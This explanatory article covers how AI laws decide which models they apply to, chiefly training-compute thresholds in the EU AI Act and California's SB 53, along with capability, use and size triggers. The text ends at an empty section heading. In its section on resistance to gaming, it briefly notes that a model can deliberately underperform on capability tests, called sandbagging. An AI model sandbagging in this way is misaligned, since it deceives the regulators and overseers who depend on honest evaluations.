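# Compute thresholds, capability tests and use cases as triggers for AI regulation

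## What decides which AI systems a law covers?

Governments began to write rules specifically for artificial intelligence in the early 2020s. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California followed in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). None of these rules treats all AI alike, because a spam filter, a program that ranks job applicants and a chatbot that can write working software raise different problems. Each rule instead contains a test, called a regulatory trigger, that determines which systems or companies have obligations under it.

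In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) advised lawmakers to start from the risk a law should reduce and then name the technique, application or capability that causes it. Schuett argued against basing a law's scope on whether a system counts as AI, because many definitions of AI depend on achieving goals or behaving intelligently. Such definitions include game-playing programs that need no regulation. Read strictly, they also exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal.

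### Triggers and obligations

A trigger determines who a rule covers, and an obligation is what they must then do, such as publish a document, run safety tests or report accidents. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) break the design of a rule for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many distinct tasks and be used in many products) into five questions: which risks the rule targets, which models could pose them, what measurable feature those models share, at what value of that feature concern begins, and what the developers of models above that value must do. The first four questions lead to the trigger, and the fifth concerns the obligation.

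Legislators can adjust a law's trigger separately from what it imposes on covered companies, as they did in California. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists late amendments that weakened the bill in both ways. One raised the annual revenue above which a developer owes the fullest duties from $100 million to $500 million, which let companies out of the heavier duties. Others lightened the law for companies still covered by dropping a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

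### Why the test is nearly always a proxy

Ideally a law would attach duties to risk itself, meaning the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, as rules in some industries do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. It also cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Risk is harder to estimate for general-purpose AI, because there is little historical data and harm can come about in an enormous number of ways. The paper therefore considers risk the right measure in theory, but unreliable in practice. It recommends using risk estimates to help decide which capabilities are worrying, and then testing models for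 those capabilities.

So lawmakers fall back on a proxy, something they can measure that tends to rise with risk. One such proxy is training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, which tend to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler defend compute triggers but call compute a very crude proxy, because all three relationships are imprecise. The relationship between capabilities and risk depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack. Testing capabilities directly doesn't rely on the first two relationships, but it takes more effort and gives less certain results.

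*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. But it acknowledges that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why legislators keep choosing compute, revenue and spending as triggers.

When the proxy is a number, the trigger is a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule". The rule compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a set value, and systems above that value get more regulatory scrutiny than those below. The report points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides systems into two groups. Two models that differ by one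 percent in training compute are practically the same, yet a threshold that falls between them covers only one.

### Five kinds of trigger

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is the most common threshold in laws aimed at the most capable models. The EU AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶. Training compute does not directly measure what a model does.

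Capability tests are run on the finished model. A rule might cover any model that scores above a set level at finding software vulnerabilities. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with the American limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories check by testing the product. AI tests are somewhat less reliable than this comparison suggests, because a language model's score depends on how the questions are worded and on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the model's full ability.

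Use-based triggers attach duties to what an AI system does, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding on public benefits, regardless of how the model was made. They usually have no numerical threshold, but a law can base one on scale of use. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

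A rule can also depend on autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. The definition of AI in a 2018 US defence statute, for example, includes systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, but a model's autonomy does not affect whether the law covers its developer.

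Finally, a trigger may depend on the developer's size, measured by revenue, staff or spending. Legislators already use size this way in other fields. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision, and labour law exempts very small businesses from some record-keeping duties. In AI regulation, this trigger mostly spares small firms the cost of compliance, but a small firm can still build a powerful model.

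### Counting operations

Compute rules set their thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A FLOP count is the total number of these steps, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

In Heim and Koessler's worked example, an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres around 2020, performs up to 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the precision they assume. One chip running at that rate for a week completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A total of 10²⁶ FLOP is roughly 530,000 times as much, and would take about 10,000 of these chips a year.

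Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of California's 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler estimate, at 2024 prices and on rather optimistic assumptions, that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments.

### When each trigger can first be checked

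The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages a model passes through. In pre-training, developers train it on enormous quantities of text, images or other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, to produce a general "base model". Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, adapts that model through further training on selected data or rewards for good answers. Developers then build the model (such as GPT-5) into a system (such as ChatGPT) by adding an interface, filters and sometimes tools such as web access. After release, the computation the finished model performs each time somebody uses it is called inference compute.

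| Trigger | Earliest estimate | Firm answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan for the run | End of training, or later if fine-tuning counts |
| Capability | During training, on unfinished versions | After post-training, though later improvements can change it |
| Use | When someone designs a product around the model | Once the product is in service |
| Autonomy | When developers connect the model to tools and set its permissions | Once the system is in service |
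| Developer size | Before training, from the company's accounts | The same, if the rule looks at the previous year |

The obligations a law can attach to a trigger depend on when developers can tell whether they are covered. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a law can hardly require a developer to follow certain practices for its training data if the developer learns only after deployment that it is covered. Similarly, a duty to protect a model from theft during training needs a trigger that the developer can check before training begins, which leaves compute and company size.

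Even for compute, lawmakers must decide which stages to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning then usually added only about 1 percent to the total. California's SB 53 counts the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. California's approach has held up better because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used (inference). Neither approach counts inference, and none of the training-compute regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches an obligation to it.

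### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any proxy produces two kinds of error. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation given the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett bases the objections to both on general legal principles, since over-inclusion violates proportionality and under-inclusion makes a law ineffective.

Suppose 200 models are on the market and 10 of them could give real help to someone planning a serious cyberattack. Nobody knows which 10, so the legislature uses a compute threshold to decide which models the law covers.

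| Compute line | Models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ | 30 | 22 | 2 |
| 10²⁶ | 6 | 1 | 5 |

No compute threshold covers every dangerous model and no harmless ones, because some dangerous models needed less compute than some harmless ones. The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose compliance costs $1 million per model, all of it wasted if the model is harmless, and each dangerous model the law misses causes an expected loss of *L* million dollars. The mistakes then cost, in millions of dollars, 80 at the lowest threshold, 22 + 2*L* at the middle one and 1 + 5*L* at the highest. The highest threshold is cheapest if *L* is below 7, the middle one if *L* is between 7 and 29, and the lowest if *L* is above 29.

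If the obligation were instead a one-page notification costing $100,000 per model, both break-even points would fall by a factor of ten, to 0.7 and 2.9, and a low threshold would be much easier to justify. Lawmakers therefore need to set the trigger and the obligation together, even though they are separate. Heim and Koessler reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They argue that crude proxies should go with less costly and less definitive requirements, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds.

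In practice, nobody can fill in the last two columns of such a table, and people disagree about *L*. Some lawmakers knowingly accept under-inclusion. In the findings of SB 53 (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and left them for later legislation.

### Criteria for judging a trigger

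Six properties make one trigger better than another. The first is how closely it correlates with risk. A closer correlation means the law covers fewer low-risk systems and misses fewer high-risk ones. In a preliminary ranking of possible metrics, Heim and Koessler rated the correlation with risk as medium for training compute, medium to high for capability evaluations and high for direct risk estimates. They rated ease of measurement as high for training compute, medium for capability evaluations and low for risk estimates.

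A trigger is knowable early if a company can tell, before it trains or releases a model, whether the rule will apply. It is simple if finding out takes little work. Simplicity also matters constitutionally, because EU law requires that people be able to know precisely what their obligations are, and American courts can strike down a statute so vague that ordinary people must guess at its meaning. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) accordingly recommends that each element of a definition correspond to something that can be observed or documented.

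The literature disagrees most about the fourth property, outside verifiability. Heim and Koessler rate training compute high because a data centre's operator can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. Bommasani and colleagues lean the other way, noting that outsiders may be able to rerun a capability test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's hardware. Practice so far supports the second view. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. An earlier AI rule in New York shows why this matters. Bommasani and colleagues recount that companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

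Resistance to gaming is how hard a trigger makes it for companies to evade the law. Cutting compute normally makes a model worse, which discourages evasion, but distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, weakens this deterrent. Capability tests are easier to game because a company can choose convenient tests, or a model can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The sixth property is ease of updating. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to change the metric as well as the threshold, because a measure that tracks risk today may stop doing so.

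California wrote several of these criteria into law. Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code, added by SB 53, requires the California Department of Technology to review SB 53's three scope definitions every year. Under subdivision (b), the department must consider three factors that match the criteria above almost exactly: whether a person can determine before training or deployment that the definitions apply, how complex that determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. The department must also consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government, as well as thresholds in federal law and international standards. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

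Subdivision (b) does not mention gaming. The only link to risk is indirect, through an instruction elsewhere in the section that the definitions should keep tracking the frontier of AI development. The law provides for an annual review, but the department only sends recommendations to the Legislature, the first by 1 January 2027, and changing the number takes a new statute. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but legislators removed that power.

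## Why did lawmakers choose training compute?

Executive Order 14110 was the first legal rule to use a training compute threshold, and the EU AI Act followed. Heim and Koessler defend the choice with an argument that rests on five premises:

1. The more compute developers use to train a general-purpose model, the more capable it tends to be.
2. More capable models tend to pose greater risks.
3. Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate cheaply.
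4. Developers can estimate the number before training begins.
5. Outsiders can check the number without seeing the model itself.

They conclude that compute is currently the best metric for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny. Because the claim is comparative, it can hold even if each premise is somewhat weak, as long as the other metrics are weaker.

### Scaling laws

The evidence that compute brings capability comes from scaling laws. Researchers train models of many sizes, measure each one's loss on text outside its training data, and fit a curve. The curve is usually a power law, *L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *b* are estimated constants. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21 percent. These gains are small but dependable, and developers kept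 paying for them. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.

Scaling laws also describe the best balance between compute, training data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a developer who adds chips without adding data gets a smaller improvement for the money. Larger training runs also reach lower loss when researchers compare models from different developers. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a plot of 231 language models that shows this.

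Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and abilities improve less smoothly than loss. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, and scores jumped once training passed about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. If an answer earns credit only when every digit is right, a model can improve steadily and still score zero. That may explain the jumps, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because a cyberattack that nearly works still fails. Either way, nobody can use a loss curve to predict how much compute will produce a dangerous ability.

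Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute does not reliably predict a model's abilities, one of her main objections to compute rules. Scaling laws have held up only for loss during pre-training, she writes, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Skill at writing code has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have scaled erratically. Erben and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, also report that compute weakly predicts a model's average performance over many tasks and is unreliable for any single task. That matters because the fears behind these laws are often about single abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

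Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Erben and colleagues estimate that one preference-tuning step for Tülu 405B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the original model's compute. The step raised an aggregate performance score from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is modest, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected that such methods would rarely let a model catch up with one pre-trained on many times more compute. That expectation is weaker now that post-training accounts for a growing share of capability gains.

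### From capability to risk

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more danger from more capable models. Such a model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its errors will affect more of them. They acknowledge that more capable models are also more accurate and harder to trick, which reduces the danger, and nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

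Hooker points out that a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same number of operations identically, even if only one has had safety training. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a Cohere primer for policymakers that draws on Hooker's essay, compares this to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, regardless of whether the current runs a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. The primer's own example is a pair of similar language models, one that searches a historical archive and one that summarises hospital patients' notes.

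Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They would leave bias in hiring or public services mainly to rules about particular uses, and copyright and privacy to rules for all general-purpose models. They would use compute thresholds for large-scale harm, especially the possibility that models bigger than any yet built will have dangerous abilities nobody has seen. The newsletter Transformer, in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, calls these "anticipated" risks. According to Cohere, the European Commission gave a similar reason for its own threshold, saying that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above it well enough and that those models could pose systemic risks.

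Hooker objects that no government has explained why the threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations rather than some other number. The Commission has partly answered this by explaining that it set its threshold near the largest models of the time, at the limit of existing experience. But a threshold chosen for that reason has to move as experience grows, and it gives no grounds for thinking that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is dangerous in itself.

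### Counting the operations

Developers have no standard procedure for measuring training compute, but Erben and colleagues describe two ways to do it. The parameter-based method starts from the design of the model. Training text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives:

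operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

operations = chips × training time in seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. For language models it is typically 20 to 60 percent, because chips spend time moving data and waiting for earlier calculations to finish.

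Two models from 2024 illustrate the arithmetic. Newer models have long since surpassed both, but Meta and DeepSeek published the figures needed for the parameter-based method.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
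| EU threshold, 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Californian threshold, 10²⁶ | Below | Below |

The hardware-based method gives a similar result for Llama. Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the run lasted 70 days (about 6 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, the total is about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. At 20 percent utilisation it would be 2 × 10²⁵, and at 60 percent 6 × 10²⁵. All three figures fall between the European and Californian thresholds, so for a run of that length the guess about utilisation doesn't affect the model's legal position.

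DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama, but it is a mixture of experts, a model divided into parts of which only a few work on any given token. Counting all 671 billion parameters would put its training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters active for each token, since the others perform no operations on it. Hooker recommended in 2024 that regulators count the compute of every expert, not only the active ones. When the experts train together, the formula already does this, because different tokens activate different experts and the sum over all tokens includes the work done on each.

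The chip records are less conclusive for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H800s, which can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used for much of the work. At full speed the total would be 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At typical utilisation it would be between 4 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the EU threshold. A regulator with the chip records and a typical utilisation rate, but no details of the model, couldn't tell whether the threshold applied. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both calculations, so that a large gap between them can prompt questions.

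The unit of compute can also change. Some experimental models replace multiplications with simpler one-bit operations, and by one conversion in Erben and colleagues' work, the 6 in the formula would fall to about 0.16. Heim and Koessler regard the exact method as secondary because training compute has grown about fourfold a year. They are right for tracking the industry, but a law applies to one model at a time, and a factor of two decides whether it covers a model near the threshold.

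The premise that developers know early how much compute they will use is better supported, because a large run is too expensive to begin without a budget. Erben and colleagues judge that a developer would be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They add that predicting this is harder when a company trains a model continuously or in many stages, since it's unclear which run the estimate refers to.

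### Hooker's critique and the replies

Hooker argues more broadly that the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly for any fixed threshold to keep working. Cleaner data, fine-tuning and new architectures let small models do what once required large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, the best daily scores among models with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Aya 23 8B, which Hooker's own lab built, beat BLOOM 176B.

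These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they rank models by parameters rather than training compute. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes only about 4 × 10²³. The comparisons also set newer models against older ones. Transformer acknowledges that smaller models sometimes perform better, but replies that the frontier language models of the day had consistently been those with the most training compute. The comparisons do show that reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year, and Heim and Koessler agree that this is one reason regulators will have to adjust thresholds.

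A company might escape the law by finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Heim and Koessler class such improvements as ordinary progress rather than evasion. Cohere worries that a threshold gives developers an extra reason to pursue them and stay below the line. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that many developers already have strong reasons to economise without a legal incentive, including startups, universities and Chinese companies cut off from the best chips by US export controls.

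Several of Hooker's objections concern what a count of training operations leaves out. A developer can add abilities to a finished model with almost no extra training compute, by giving it a search tool or letting users paste whole books into it. Companies often chain several models together, and the laws Hooker examined did not specify whether to add up their training compute. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which a developer could avoid by keeping biological data below half of the dataset. A single threshold is also stricter for multilingual models, which need extra compute for each language.

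Erben and colleagues have since proposed answers to some questions about which compute to count. They would leave out abandoned experiments and would not add together the compute of separate models that only vote on answers or divide up the work. They concede that each definition gives developers an incentive to follow the letter of the rule while avoiding its purpose, so regulators would have to keep revising the definitions.

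Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with a relative one that would cover perhaps the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. The EU defines poverty in a similar way, as income below 60 percent of the median, so the line moves as incomes do. Hooker argues that fixed cut-offs suit quantities that barely change over the years, such as birth weight. A relative threshold would adjust as models improve, but a developer couldn't know before training whether a model would be covered, because that would depend on what competitors released that year.

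Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges how existing rules use compute, which is mostly to decide who must report and test. The EU AI Act lets a company argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. Cohere's primer does not reject compute thresholds outright, but recommends clearer counting rules and additional measures alongside compute.

### Do compute lines protect small developers?

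Lawmakers also chose compute because they didn't want to burden startups and universities. Training costs rise in proportion to compute, so a high enough threshold covers only companies with a lot of money. In autumn 2024, the month after Governor Newsom questioned thresholds of this kind, Transformer defended them, arguing that small companies would suffer most from their removal. Without some filter, a law aimed at dangerous capabilities would require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous, and many startups could not afford those tests, though large companies could.

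This is a good argument for having a filter, but it doesn't show that the filter should be compute. Transformer considers the alternatives worse because user numbers and developer spending track performance less closely than compute does, and regulators can count users only after release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues for revenue instead in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue Based Thresholds*. The two filters differ most for a young company that has raised a lot of money but sold little. A revenue threshold exempts it, while a compute threshold covers it if its model used enough training compute. The underlying disagreement is about whether such a company needs protection or supervision.

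The protection also weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler note that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. At that rate, the run of 10²⁵ operations that they priced at $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in 2026. Unless legislators raise a fixed threshold, it will cover smaller and smaller companies each year, even if they do nothing that larger ones didn't do earlier.

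### Who checks the number?

The premise that outsiders can check compute is the least tested in practice, because regulators have so far relied on developers' own figures. Cloud companies are the obvious independent source, because they already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use. It was 95 percent accurate across ten kinds of model in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Neither method helps much when a developer owns its chips or spreads a training run over several providers. Tamper-resistant meters inside the chips could help in these cases, but chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to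 get them into wide use.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act gives European regulators access to cloud companies' data, according to Erben and colleagues. Without that access, regulators could still investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, and protect employees who report undeclared training runs.

Transformer argues that the danger of cheating is small because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to risk being caught lying to a government about it. This is plausible for the largest training runs but less so near the EU threshold, where a run costs a few million dollars. A company near the threshold may also be able to stay under it without lying, because the total depends heavily on which operations it counts.

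Outsiders have little success estimating the training compute of current models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models and could cite only a researcher's speculation that Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations. Better information came from Anthropic, which disclosed that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training, and often considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post notes that this leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. If the figures are right, several models near the frontier in 2026 did not cross California's line on their own, and the public knows this only because Anthropic chose to publish the figures.

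Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. These audits would show how a company divides its chips between research, safety work and serving customers. To check whether a model crosses a compute threshold, an auditor would also have to trace the operations that went into it.

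## How does the EU AI Act pick out general-purpose models?

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. The rules for systems depend on use, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of use. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates these models by their capabilities.

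A company has to work out whether its model is general-purpose and, if so, whether it poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. In practice it starts with compute, measured in FLOP, which gives a provisional answer to both questions. The model's abilities can overturn that answer. The Act's duties fall on the model's "provider", the company that develops the model (or has someone develop it) and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is located.

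### The 10²³ line

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition contains no number, so developers could not easily tell whether their models met it. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* added an indicative criterion, under which the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

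The number comes from a passage in the Act's preamble, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Compute rises with both, so one compute figure can stand in for the two. The Commission's consultation draft set the threshold at 10²². Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final version, describes this as one of several points on which the Commission's position evolved. The Commission says it changed the threshold because its smallest reference models had been academic or non-profit research projects, which it decided were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

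The threshold of 10²³ FLOP corresponds only loosely to a billion parameters. Among the eight unnamed models that the Commission used to justify it, one has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, because it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and put it above the threshold.

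The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech can take 10²⁴ FLOP to train and still fall outside the definition, because its task is narrow. A chess or weather model trained with the same amount of compute doesn't meet the criterion, since it generates neither language nor pictures from text. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of tasks well. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and may take benchmarks into account in future.

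The provider of a general-purpose model has duties only once it places the model on the EU market. Offering the model through a programming interface, a download or a chatbot counts as placing it on the market. So does using it internally, if the process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

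### High-impact capabilities

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, but this presumption is rebuttable, so the company can try to disprove it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still has that number, so the amendments that postponed the high-risk rules did not change it.

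The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The legal test for these capabilities is relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the bar to rise as models improve.

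Designation is meant for models that the number misses. When the Commission designates a model it must use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce them, and they come to seven:

| Point | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens |
| (c) | Training compute, in FLOP or inferred from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training |
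| (d) | Types of input and output (text, images, biological sequences), and the state of the art for each |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use |
| (f) | Reach in the EU market, presumed high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access |
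| (g) | Number of registered end-users |

Four of the annex's seven criteria describe how developers made the model or what goes in and out of it, one describes what it can do, and two describe how widely people use it. The 10,000-user figure creates a presumption only that the model's reach is high, which is one of the criteria. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria. The annex doesn't weight them, so a provider below 10²⁵ FLOP can't calculate whether the European Commission will designate its model.

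In its answers to common questions about AI agents, the European Commission states that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. The Act thus lets regulators consider traits that a count of training operations leaves out, but only for one model at a time.

A service's reach can also bring its provider under a different EU law. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. In an analysis of that decision, Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher at the think tank interface, regards the Digital Services Act as the main framework for risks from the service's design and use (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). But that law does not regulate how companies train models, so duties concerning the model have to come from the AI Act.

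An early European Commission document describes a research project at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, on what should count as a general-purpose model. The centre later assembled a pool of experts to advise on that question and on which models pose systemic risk, and the Commission drew on their advice for the 2025 guidelines.

### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. This period can start before training does, because the Commission expects companies to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins and to notify it if the total will exceed 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A provider whose estimate is below that threshold must keep tracking compute while it develops the model. The notification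 gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the provider made it.

The provider can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider can support this with benchmark results or, before training is finished, with forecasts from scaling laws. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and asks whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The argument might work for a company that trained a model today similar to Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2024, because the company could point to many stronger models.

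A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it is harmless. The Commission has made this argument much harder by refusing to consider safeguards, whether in place or planned. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are how the provider meets its duties. This partly answers Hooker's complaint that a compute threshold treats two models alike even if only one has had safety training. Officials treat them alike deliberately, because a company that could leave the regime by installing safeguards would then have no legal duty to maintain them.

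A provider's obligations continue while the Commission considers its arguments. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the full obligations have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the obligations end only when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the acceptance change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

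The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. The designation applies from the moment the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it. The duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of all models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

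### Changing the number

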